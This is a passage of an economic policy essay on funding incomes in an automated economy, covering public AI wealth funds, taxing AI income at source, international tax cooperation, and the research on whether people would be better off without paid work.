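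Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support a 50 per cent stake, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give a stake to every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI left governments and companies to work out how to finance it.

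In July OpenAI reportedly offered the American government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the talks were at an early stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that no other company had agreed to take part. The table shows what each fund would pay if it spent 5 per cent of its value a year, and how large a fund would have to be to make larger payments.

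| | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% stake | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| Fund for a basic income | $69 trillion | $10,000 |
| Fund for a high income | $412 trillion | $60,000 |

The last figure is more than eight times what all American companies were worth when Altman wrote his essay. A fund could therefore pay a high income only after the economy had grown enormously and the fund owned a large part of it.

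Both the government and Anthropic have shown interest in giving people shares directly. OpenAI's donation could go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Rajan objects that donated shares and Trump accounts are far too small to make anyone wealthy, and the arithmetic above supports him.

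Scott Santens, a long-time campaigner for basic income, wants a fund that pays money out rather than accumulating wealth. Under his plan, companies with more than $100 million in revenue or value would issue 1.5 per cent in new shares each year to a dividend fund. About 35,000 firms would qualify by revenue alone. The plan is similar to Altman's levy, but with a lower rate and no levy on land. At Altman's 2021 figure for the value of American companies, it would raise at most about $2,200 a person a year.

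### Can people sell their stakes?

If people can sell their shares, ownership will concentrate again. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them almost immediately for a little cash. Poorer people have good reasons to sell, such as overdue rent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policy would keep reducing inequality only if people could not transfer or accumulate stakes.

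But a stake that nobody can sell is hard to distinguish from a cash payment. Its owner receives money every year but can't use the stake to buy a house or start a business. Altman's plan would forbid people from selling or borrowing against future payments from the fund, although they could apparently sell shares they had already received. Trammell and Ho note that a government might put the same restriction on a basic income. Ownership then adds only the right to vote at company meetings and the protection courts give to property. Roemer's coupons are a compromise, since people could swap one fund for another but never cash out.

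### Who votes the shares, and what if they fall?

A public wealth fund avoids the problem of sales by concentrating control in the state. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote half the shares in every large AI company. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, and at most four could belong to one party. The commission's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. That could make AI companies behave better, but it could also reduce the dividends, which the fund pays out of the companies' value.

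A writer in the newsletter Forward Future objects that a state with shares becomes "both referee and player", and that a later government could use the votes to reward friends and punish enemies. The state might also hesitate to regulate companies whose share prices fund its citizens' payments. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out a failing company, but a future Congress could still do so another way. Non-voting shares would remove much of this risk, but they would also give the state no say over what the companies do.

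Share prices are also an unreliable basis for a regular income. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78 per cent between 2000 and 2002 and took about fifteen years to recover. A similar fall would cut Sanders's $1,020 to about $220 within a couple of years. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office argues that companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but half the loss would fall on the fund, and therefore on the people it pays.

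A crash caused by disappointing AI would hurt less, since people would still have their jobs. A crash would be worse if AI replaced workers while competition destroyed AI companies' profits. Growiec and colleagues expect something like this in the long run, as income shifts from AI software to chips and robots. A fund that held only shares in AI laboratories would then miss out on that income. A fund based on Sanders's broader list, which includes data centres, chips and robots, would be better protected, and one that held every kind of company would be safer still.

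### Alaska's fund

Alaska already owned the land under its largest oil field, so it didn't have to buy or take a stake from anyone. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, and since 1982 the state has paid an equal yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children.

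For more than thirty years, Alaska followed a formula that paid out roughly half of the fund's investment income, averaged over five years, as a dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, cutting the dividend from just over $2,000 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs a yearly vote by the legislature, like any other spending.

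A 2018 law lets the state withdraw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, and legislators divide the money between dividends and public services. The findings in Sanders's bill list dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, in 1982, when prices were less than a third of today's.

Alaska's fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, so 5 per cent of it came to at least $4 billion, or about $5,400 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, who received less than a fifth of that. The constitution protects the capital but not the payment, so the dividend was as vulnerable to budget pressures as any tax-funded benefit, even though the state owned the fund. The cut also took the same amount from rich and poor residents. A state income tax, which Alaska does not have, could have raised the same money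 mainly from people with high incomes.

### The case for private owners and a tax

Some economists would keep companies privately owned and tax them. Investors who risk their own money have a strong reason to watch how managers spend it, while directors with several public goals can excuse almost any loss by pointing to one of them. The government can collect taxes without choosing companies' directors. A legislature can also lower a harmful tax more easily than it can return half of a company to its former shareholders.

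The threshold in Sanders's bill would give founders good reason to stay small or sell their companies before reaching it. A company whose AI business took in $199 million would owe nothing, while one that took in $201 million would owe half its shares. A gradual levy like Altman's avoids this sudden jump, but because it applies every year, it lowers the return on new investment, as a tax on profits does.

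Altman replies that companies can hide profits, delay them or move them offshore, whereas shareholders benefit whenever the share price rises, so citizens who owned shares would want companies to succeed. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners who pay a heavy capital tax also have more reason to evade it, move their capital abroad and lobby for the payment to grow slowly. Taxes do have these weaknesses, but a levy in shares would give owners reason for some of the same behaviour until the state has the shares.

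A well-designed tax can come very close to ownership. The 40 per cent cash-flow tax in the previous section in effect makes the state a partner that puts in 40 per cent of the money and has no vote. New companies come under such a tax automatically, whereas a fund would have to buy into them. But the state gets only a share of the economic rent for free, so spreading the ownership of existing fortunes would still require a levy.

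## What if the owners live in another country?

In the ten-person village, a tax on residents' income worked because the owner lived there. Suppose the owner moves abroad after automation and leaves the machines running. The nine workers earn 3 each, half their old wage, and the 270 a year from the machines goes to someone who no longer pays tax in the village. A 30 per cent tax on residents' income now takes 0.9 from each worker and gives 0.9 back. The Gini coefficient among the remaining villagers is zero, but they are all poorer than before automation.

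The village could still tax income where it arises. A 30 per cent tax on the 270, whoever owns the machines, would raise 81 and pay each worker 9. Tax lawyers call this taxation at source, as opposed to taxation by residence. A country whose machines belong to foreigners needs this kind of tax to fund a payment from the machines' income. Growiec and colleagues leave whatever foreigners earn from capital and AI out of their equation for national income. They add that inequality among residents is the same whether foreign owners or self-governing AI systems keep that money.

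### How income from AI leaves a country

Taxing a warehouse robot at source is simple because the robot has to be in the warehouse. Income from software is easier to move abroad. Suppose an American AI company has a British subsidiary that sells services for £100 million a year and has ordinary costs of £60 million. Its profit is £40 million, and Britain's 25 per cent corporation tax takes £10 million. If the parent charges the subsidiary a licence fee of £35 million for using its AI model and brand, the profit falls to £5 million and the tax to £1.25 million.

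Other businesses buy AI from abroad as a cloud service. A British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary or American parent, so OpenAI can earn money in Britain with little or no taxable business there. The customer also deducts the bill from its own taxable profit. Any profit that remains in the country after such charges belongs to the foreign shareholders. The government can tax this profit and withhold more tax when it is paid abroad as dividends, but tax treaties usually limit the withholding.

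A consumption tax avoids some of these problems because it applies to whatever residents buy. But it was attractive largely because it would eventually fall on the owners' wealth, and foreign owners spend most of that wealth in their own countries, where the tax doesn't apply.

### A model with owners at home or abroad

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulation to find out which taxes still work when foreigners own the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models four sectors: 2,000 households, the firms, the government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one sector is a receipt for another, so money can't appear or vanish. Households earn different returns on their wealth, and those with high returns tend to keep earning them, which gradually concentrates ownership. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about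 0.63 and the richest 1 per cent hold about 24 per cent of wealth, similar to the figures in rich countries.

In the full version, people do routine work alongside robots and cognitive work alongside AI computing hardware. Machines start out doing half the tasks in each kind of work and eventually do about 95 per cent of the routine tasks and 99 per cent of the cognitive ones. In each kind of work, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 0.6. Robots lose 5 per cent of their value a year, and AI hardware loses 18 per cent.

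Wossnig's central assumption is that robots earn only a competitive return, while AI also earns an economic rent. Any manufacturer can build similar robots or lease similar chips, so competition pushes down what their owners earn. A leading AI model is harder to copy, so its owner can charge more than it costs to run. Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, based on research finding that American companies' prices rose from about 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent above it in 2016. The rent comes to about 13 per cent of national output.

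### When the owners live at home

If the AI companies' owners live in the country, as most do in the United States, the rent stays there but goes mainly to people who already own capital. The Gini coefficient for wealth is then about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owners are foreign. A 5 per cent wealth tax lowers it to about 0.54.

An earlier version of the model, which doesn't separate AI from robots, produced far larger effects. A 2 per cent annual wealth tax cut the coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax combined with a universal payment cut it only to 0.58. As in the village, the payment did little to change who owned the machines. Higher wealth taxes brought no further gain. At 5 per cent, the coefficient was 0.17 and households had moved nearly 8 per cent of their wealth abroad.

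Wossnig acknowledges that the fall to 0.15 is an upper limit. In his model the state takes shares from their owners at book value, so the tax doesn't depress share prices or force anyone to sell in a hurry. The effect is also much smaller in the version with an AI rent, which is another reason not to rely on the 0.15 figure. The ranking of the two taxes is more credible than the size of the gap between them, because a wealth tax acts directly on ownership.

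### When the owners live abroad

When a country such as Britain imports its AI, the rent goes abroad every year as a licence fee. Ordinary corporation tax raises almost nothing, because companies deduct the fee and competition has eliminated most other profits. The table shows the long-run results of taxes that a government could add.

| Added tax | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
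|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on the value AI adds, including the rent | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees as they leave, paid out equally | 4.0% | 40% |
| The robot tax and the AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The tax on robots is easy to collect but does not capture the economic rent. A domestic wealth tax does not capture it either, because the owners and their intellectual property are abroad. Only the levy on AI and the tax on licence fees sent abroad capture it, because they apply where the revenue arises.

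Even these would fund only a small payment. In a country with output of 40,000 a person, the 30 per cent tax on licence fees would fund 1,600 a year for each resident. Taking the entire rent would fund 5,200, about half the cost of a payment worth a quarter of output.

Foreign ownership grows because the AI company has to spend the pounds it receives on British goods and services or on British assets. In the main version of the model it can only buy assets, so it acquires most of the capital stock. If it spends everything on goods and services, it owns none of the capital, but British investment falls and output is about a quarter lower. Wossnig considers an even split between the two plausible, so the figure of 70 per cent is an extreme case.

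Foreign ownership also depends on the rent. In the version without a rent, foreigners began with 60 per cent of the capital, and domestic savers and the state gradually bought them out until foreigners held less than 5 per cent. If AI companies gain more pricing power or replace firms staffed by people, the rent could rise to between a fifth and half of output. Foreign ownership would then reach 82 to 99 per cent.

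### Moving the servers and moving the accounts

In the model, moving four fifths of the AI hardware abroad barely changes the long-run revenue from an AI levy, because the levy applies to the value that AI produces for customers in the country. For the same reason, subsidising data centres is a poor substitute for a levy. The common objection that companies will move their data centres to escape AI taxes is stronger in the United States, where a tax on American providers would not apply to foreign ones.

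Companies can more easily change where they record the income, for example by routing the licence fee through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. When the foreign owner gets better at this, revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. The levy can also discourage companies from offering their best AI. If this response is moderate, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, a large loss for a tax that raises 4 or 5 per cent of output.

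Competition is an alternative to taxing the rent. If rival companies release open-weight models, as Chinese laboratories do, the price of AI falls and the rent shrinks. Foreign ownership falls towards zero in the simulation, but the state has no rent left to tax. A country that imports AI might still be better off, because its people and firms would keep all the money they would have paid in rent, instead of recovering less than a third of it. But the labour share barely moves, because much of the gain goes to domestic owners of capital. The government would have to tax those owners to share the gain.

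This is one author's model, and several of its assumptions are uncertain. Wossnig sets the timetable of automation and the size of the rent himself. AI laboratories lose money today, so the rent is a guess about a mature industry. The model leaves out recessions, inflation, share prices and retaliation by other governments, and the people in it follow fixed rules even when policies change. The ranking of the taxes holds when he varies the rent from 10 to 40 per cent of the value that cognitive work adds. But the ranking follows largely from his assumption that the rent belongs to foreign-owned software, where a tax on robots can't reach it. In another version, robots earn a rent from the software that runs them, and again only the taxes at source capture it.

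### Why capital could leave faster

If a country taxes the machines themselves, their owners can build the next ones somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this easier for three reasons. Factories will no longer need skilled workers nearby, so investors can build them almost anywhere. New technology may let machines operate in international waters or in space, outside every country's borders. And when an economy grows fast, most of its machines are new, so investors can soon move most of the capital by investing elsewhere.

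An investor might have equal amounts of capital in two countries when one of them raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country and capital returns 5 per cent a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the one that raised its tax in around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes less than a year.

Wear and obsolescence speed this up, because the investor also stops replacing old machines in the high-tax country. The table shows how many years it takes for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax country.

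| Growth of total capital | No loss of value | 10% loss of value a year | 30% loss of value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 8.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 18% a year | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, a country that raises taxes could lose much of its capital before the next election. This assumes that investors move everything they can. But some machines have to be near customers, cheap electricity or minerals, and a government can tax the income that depends on those locations without driving it away.

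Tax havens may also become harder to discipline. Today they have small economies because they have few people, so larger countries can impose sanctions on them with little harm to their own economies. In an automated economy, a haven could grow by attracting machines. If it started with 1 per cent of the world's capital and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 10 per cent, it would have more capital than the rest of the world combined in about 28 years. It might then be rich or well armed enough to ignore sanctions. Trammell and Patel mainly hope that AI will make it easier to detect cheating and to commit to punishing it, though they call this hope tenuous.

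The argument holds only if the haven can keep attracting capital for decades without running short of land or energy, and if other countries keep letting their investors send it there. A large country could respond early, while sanctions would still cost it little. The argument best supports reaching an agreement before full automation.

Benzell and Ye (2024) find in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* that capital flight matters well before that point. Their model covers 17 regions with 99 per cent of the world's population. In the main scenario, the American labour share falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share of income reaches 60 per cent by 2060. They then simulate giving Americans a universal payment of $5,000 a year on top of existing benefits.

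A payment funded by a progressive income tax or a consumption tax leaves the lowest-earning 76 per cent of Americans considerably better off, and GDP is 2 to 3 per cent lower by 2050. If the United States alone raises corporate taxes to fund it, companies leave and every group is worse off. The corporate tax base is also small, so the rate would have to be extraordinarily high. Benzell and Ye note in a footnote that the corporate tax would be more attractive if countries raised their rates together, but they don't simulate this.

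### What governments have agreed

The most important agreement so far is a global minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, negotiated it as part of a wider deal that more than 135 countries backed in 2021. If a group pays 5 per cent tax on a profit of €100 million in one country, governments can collect another €10 million. The country where the group books the profit has the first right to collect it, then the parent company's country, then others where the group operates.

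Low-tax countries therefore have a good reason to collect the extra tax themselves. Ireland expects it to raise €5 billion next year, or about €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect extra revenue. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) asks whether such places will now compete for companies in other ways, such as special incentives. More countries are adopting the tax, including Saudi Arabia in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

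The minimum tax limits how far countries can undercut each other's tax rates, but a capture rate of 15 per cent is too low to fund a payment worth a quarter of output. The money also goes mainly to the countries where companies book their profits, which are often not where their customers live. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other governments collect any shortfall. These groups must still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits booked within its borders.

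The other half of the 2021 deal would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits according to where their customers are, but it has stalled. Member countries have asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

Some governments have acted alone by taxing large technology companies' local revenue. These digital services taxes closely resemble Wossnig's levy on AI. France has charged 3 per cent since 2019 and Britain 2 per cent since 2020. The United States considers the taxes discriminatory against its companies. Wossnig reports that Canada has repealed its tax, India has dropped a similar one and Italy has agreed to reform its own.

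American pressure increased in June 2026, when President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France abolished its digital services tax (Feng, 2026). Later that month he extended the threat. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* says it covers any country that taxes American digital companies, while Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* says it covers only European Union countries that plan new taxes.

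Giving in costs Britain little at the moment, because its tax raises only about 0.03 per cent of national output, far less than a tariff on all its exports to the United States could cost. Wossnig argues that resisting will make more sense as automation advances, because a levy on AI could then raise around a hundred times as much as the current tax.

The United Nations is negotiating a broader tax convention, which African countries proposed because they have had little say in the OECD's rules. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes two accompanying protocols, one on settling disputes and one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and are due to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. Eight countries voted against the terms of the talks, including the United States, Britain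 and Japan, and the United States has said it will reject the outcome.

A disputed proposal would require countries to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match the convention, and Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports some support for it. This matters for a tax on licence fees because many treaties cap such taxes at 15 per cent or less, about half the rate in Wossnig's simulation. But the United States would still have to agree to any change in its treaty with a poor country.

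### Poor countries and cheap labour

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and few machines, so each imported machine or technique added a lot to output. According to Trammell and Patel, Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this faster growth will stop when machines can replace workers.

Suppose a rich country has machines worth 100,000 per person and a poor country has machines worth 10,000 per person. While machines need workers, investors have a reason to send extra machines to the poor country. Once machines work by themselves, they earn the same return in either place. If that return is 10 per cent, income per person is 10,000 in the rich country and 1,000 in the poor one. If both countries save the same share of their income, the poor country's income per person stays at a tenth of the rich country's for ever,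 even though both grow.

Natural resources could help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

In Benzell and Ye's simulations, companies adopt the new machines first where labour is expensive and capital is cheap, so the United States adopts them at once and China not until 2046. American demand for investment raises interest rates around the world and draws money out of countries that have not yet adopted the machines. By 2050 American GDP is more than 70 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, while world GDP is almost unchanged. If capital's share of income rises to 90 per cent or more, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa can't afford their planned welfare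 payments in the early years. In the long run, growth is so fast that governments collect more tax than they planned to spend.

Poor countries could therefore become much richer and still fall further behind, or become poorer before recovering. Cheap AI would lessen the harm, because a good medical or teaching program costs little to copy, and people could benefit from it even if their country owned none of the machines. But access to these programs would not give people an income or pay for food, housing and equipment that a country has to buy from abroad.

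### A payment for everyone in the world

If poor countries can neither earn the income from AI nor tax it, their people will depend on money from countries that can. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in 2017 that full automation would call for a basic income administered by a global body.

The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $14,500 for each of its 8.3 billion people. A quarter of that would give everyone $3,600 a year. Even if countries cooperated perfectly and output per person grew 5 per cent a year, it would take nearly sixty years for a quarter of output to cover the $60,000 payment worldwide, compared with 19 years in the United States alone.

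A small worldwide payment is more feasible in purely economic terms. Giving everyone $1,000 a year would cost $8.3 trillion, or 7 per cent of world output. If a flat 7 per cent tax on all income funded it, someone who earns $1,500 would pay about $100 and receive $1,000. The average American would pay about $5,650 more than they received. The United States would send abroad nearly 6 per cent of its output, about thirty times the roughly 0.2 per cent of national income that it has typically spent on foreign aid.

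A worldwide payment would also need a tax that the AI-owning countries agreed to enforce, a body that both rich and poor countries trusted with the money, and a way to reach people without bank accounts or identity papers. No government has proposed all of this. The American plans of 2026 would pay American residents or citizens, although the companies they would tax or take shares in earn money from customers everywhere. A windfall clause could send money abroad without a treaty, because companies would promise the money themselves.

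Until there is such a scheme, a poor country's most practical option is to tax foreign AI companies' local revenue and pay out the proceeds. Bajpai reports estimates from the campaign group Tax Justice Network that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse, equal to 49 per cent of their public health budgets. Stopping those losses would help, but would raise little compared with the cost of a universal income. Even the $1 trillion a year that campaigners hope a UN treaty could help raise for climate action would come to only about $120 a year per person worldwide.

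## Would people be better off without paid work?

A universal high income would replace people's wages, but a job also gives them a routine, colleagues and a recognised place in society. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that purpose comes from "good jobs, not redistribution". Others reply that most people work because they need the money, and that a high income would free them from jobs they would not otherwise have chosen.

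*Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) cites surveys that support both sides of the question of whether people would be better off without paid work. About half of American workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, but almost 70 per cent are not engaged in it. Almost 40 per cent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Attitudes to work have also changed over time. Ancient Thebes barred people from public office if they had practised a trade in the previous ten years.

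Susskind points out that a society without enough work would have two separate problems: how to give people an income and how to give them meaning. A universal payment directly provides only income. A job guarantee, under which the state employs anyone who wants a job, could provide both, but people would need it for meaning only if they couldn't find as much elsewhere.

### When should a payment depend on work?

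Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask how a government that could freely allocate work and income should do so to maximize total well-being. In their model, people value consumption, free time and the benefits of a job besides pay, such as company and structure. As machines produce more and human work adds less, people with the least productive and least enjoyable jobs should stop working first, because they value free time as much as anyone else does and the economy loses little. People who enjoy their jobs enough should keep working even if their work produces nothing of value.

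People who enjoy working can take a job and still keep an unconditional payment, so a government doesn't have to make payments conditional on work. Suppose machines have driven a man's wage to zero. Working would give him companionship he values at 3,000 a year but take away free time he values at 5,000, so he stays at home. Requiring him to work for his payment would leave him 2,000 a year worse off.

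His choice could still be a bad one for either of two reasons. His presence might be worth 4,000 a year to his colleagues, which he ignores when he decides (an externality). Or the company might really be worth 6,000 to him, because he doesn't realise how lonely he will be at home (an internality). A subsidy of 4,000 in the first case, or 3,000 in the second, would lead him to make the better choice. For an extra hour of work, the best subsidy is:

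subsidy = (benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) ÷ value of an extra dollar to the worker

The formula measures both benefits in units of well-being, and the division converts them into money. The formula doesn't include the wage, so a fall in wages is not in itself a reason to subsidise work. But the subsidy may need to be larger in a rich society, because an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of people who already have plenty. Either benefit can also be negative, for example when commuters slow each other down in traffic, or when someone wrongly believes that long hours make them happy. The government should then tax work instead of subsidising it.

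Korinek and Juelfs doubt that citizens would easily agree on how large these benefits are. They would consider supporting jobs for people who want them during the transition, but expect societies to find better ways of providing company and structure in the long run.

This part of the analysis also leaves out the difficulty of raising taxes. Someone who stops working today pays less tax, which is a cost to everyone else and an extra reason to encourage work. That reason disappears once people earn too little from work to be taxed.

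### Paying people to work when machines do it better

Korinek and Lockwood cite this result to support payments without work requirements. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, replies that a large universal payment would probably do little to help societies adjust to mass job displacement. He calls this an intuition and accepts that it may be impossible to know until a country tries one.

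Weinzierl suggests using revenue from consumption taxes to fund large negative tax rates, under which the state adds to people's earnings. At a rate of minus 100 per cent, someone who earns 10 takes home 20. He would use these rates to encourage tasks that pay nothing today but mean a lot to the people who do them, as well as new jobs, perhaps in developing space, that draw on uniquely human talents.

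Korinek and Juelfs's reasoning implies that people who already know an activity is meaningful need no subsidy, because a universal payment would leave them free to do it. Weinzierl's first type of work therefore merits a subsidy only if people underestimate its value to themselves or if it benefits others. He offers no evidence of either, although either may be true of some work, such as looking after lonely neighbours.

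Negative tax rates would also work badly if most human work earned very little. If machines pushed pay down to 50 cents an hour, raising it to $15 would take a rate of minus 2,900 per cent. Two neighbours could then pay each other $10 an hour for gardening, and each would collect another $290 an hour from the state. Someone who ran a choir for free would get no subsidy, because the subsidy is a percentage of pay.

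To avoid these problems, the government would have to pay by the hour and decide which activities count. Many liberal philosophers think the state should not favour one idea of a good life over another in this way, though Susskind doubts that the state could stay neutral when there is too little work for everyone. Paying 170 million Americans $20 an hour for 1,000 hours a year would cost $3.4 trillion, as much as a $10,000 payment to every resident. People who were too ill or too old to work would get nothing.

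Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs that give purpose "to both workers and those being helped". These jobs fit the formula better because other people benefit from the work. But if machines could provide the same help, that benefit would depend on people preferring a human helper.

Subsidised jobs may also fail to make people feel needed. The economist Pascual Restrepo, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, writes that "Work gave people the sense that they would be missed." A woman who knows that a machine could do her job better, and that the state pays her to do it for her own good, may enjoy her colleagues' company without feeling that anyone would miss her work.

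### What people do with a large unearned income

Lottery winners are the closest example of people who receive a large, lasting income they didn't earn. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare American winners' earnings before and after they won, and checks the results against people who won later.

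For every extra dollar of unearned income a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax and spent 60 cents more. In effect, they gave up 40 cents of after-tax earnings to work less. The poorest quarter of winners spent most of the money, while the richest quarter used more of it to work less. This supports the view that many people would choose to work less if they could afford to.

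Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners worked somewhat shorter hours and earned about $1 a year less for every $100 they had won. That fall in earnings was less than half the fall among American winners. Golosov and colleagues warn against applying results from one country to another.

Sweden also has the best evidence on how lottery winners feel. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players within groups in which only chance determined the size of the prize. Some had won a monthly income of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years, which is similar to giving one person a high income.

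A prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect didn't fade. If 100 people were ranked by satisfaction, a gain of that size would move someone in the middle up about one and a half places. If the effect grew in proportion, $1 million would move them up about 14 places. Winners were more satisfied mainly because their finances were better. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could be zero.

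The money therefore didn't make winners miserable, but most of them kept working. The survey shows that people can enjoy a large unearned income alongside a job, but it provides much less evidence about life without one.

Every adult in the Eastern Cherokee tribe receives casino payments, so the money doesn't make anyone richer than their Cherokee neighbours. The payments didn't lead parents to stop working. Researchers began following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them American Indian, a few years before the payments started.

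Jane Costello and colleagues found in 2003 that when the money lifted families out of poverty, their children's behavioural problems fell to the level of children who had never been poor, but anxiety and depression did not change. Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2010 that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest families about one more year of education by age 21. These children were also 22 per cent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17. The lasting payment brought large benefits, but it added to wages and was far too small to replace them.

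### Why does unemployment hurt?

Unemployment does much more damage than these results suggest. In the 1930s the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932, three quarters of its families had nobody in work. People borrowed fewer library books even though they had more time to read, and dropped out of political parties. Men walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street. According to Susskind, many later studies found that unemployment substantially reduces life satisfaction, even after allowing for lost income.

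Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites evidence that losing a job can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. The increase tended to be greater for men who lost more earnings, so lost income probably explains part of the harm, and a high income would prevent that part.

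Another part of the harm of unemployment comes from lost status. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, but they were no longer expected to work. In British data, Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt men less when more people around them were also out of work. If the stigma comes from breaking a social rule, it should weaken once few people work.

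The loss of activity may be harder to fix. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave one group paid work and another the same amount of money without work. Work improved mental well-being much more than money alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. Work was therefore valuable even in camps where few people had jobs. But the refugees knew its value, so by Korinek and Juelfs's reasoning they needed access to work more than a subsidy to persuade them to do it.

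### What carries over to a society with few workers

None of these groups had a high income and lived in a society where few people worked. Lottery winners have the income, but most people around them still have jobs. Part of their satisfaction may come from being richer than others, which a payment to everyone could not provide. But their friends are at work all day, and they might enjoy free time more if everyone had it. The people of Marienthal and the refugees lived among others without jobs, but they were poor.

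Retirement gives some reason for optimism. According to Korinek and Juelfs, it makes people happier on average, while unemployment fills people of working age with dread. Retirees have customs and institutions to support them, and they believe they have earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that societies could come to see the end of work as a retirement that humanity has earned, though they think this may take a new generation.

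Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that low-paid workers gain a sense of purpose when they retire. She also describes a Japanese survey in which people's sense of purpose was much more closely related to volunteering and community life than to income. Purposeful people may simply be more likely to volunteer, but the result at least shows that purpose doesn't require a wage.

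Her history of housework is less encouraging. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners could have freed American housewives from much of their labour, but standards of cleanliness rose instead, and mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt the work no longer had a purpose. Most women eventually found new roles, often in paid jobs, which may not exist after full automation. More free time doesn't guarantee company either. Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic.

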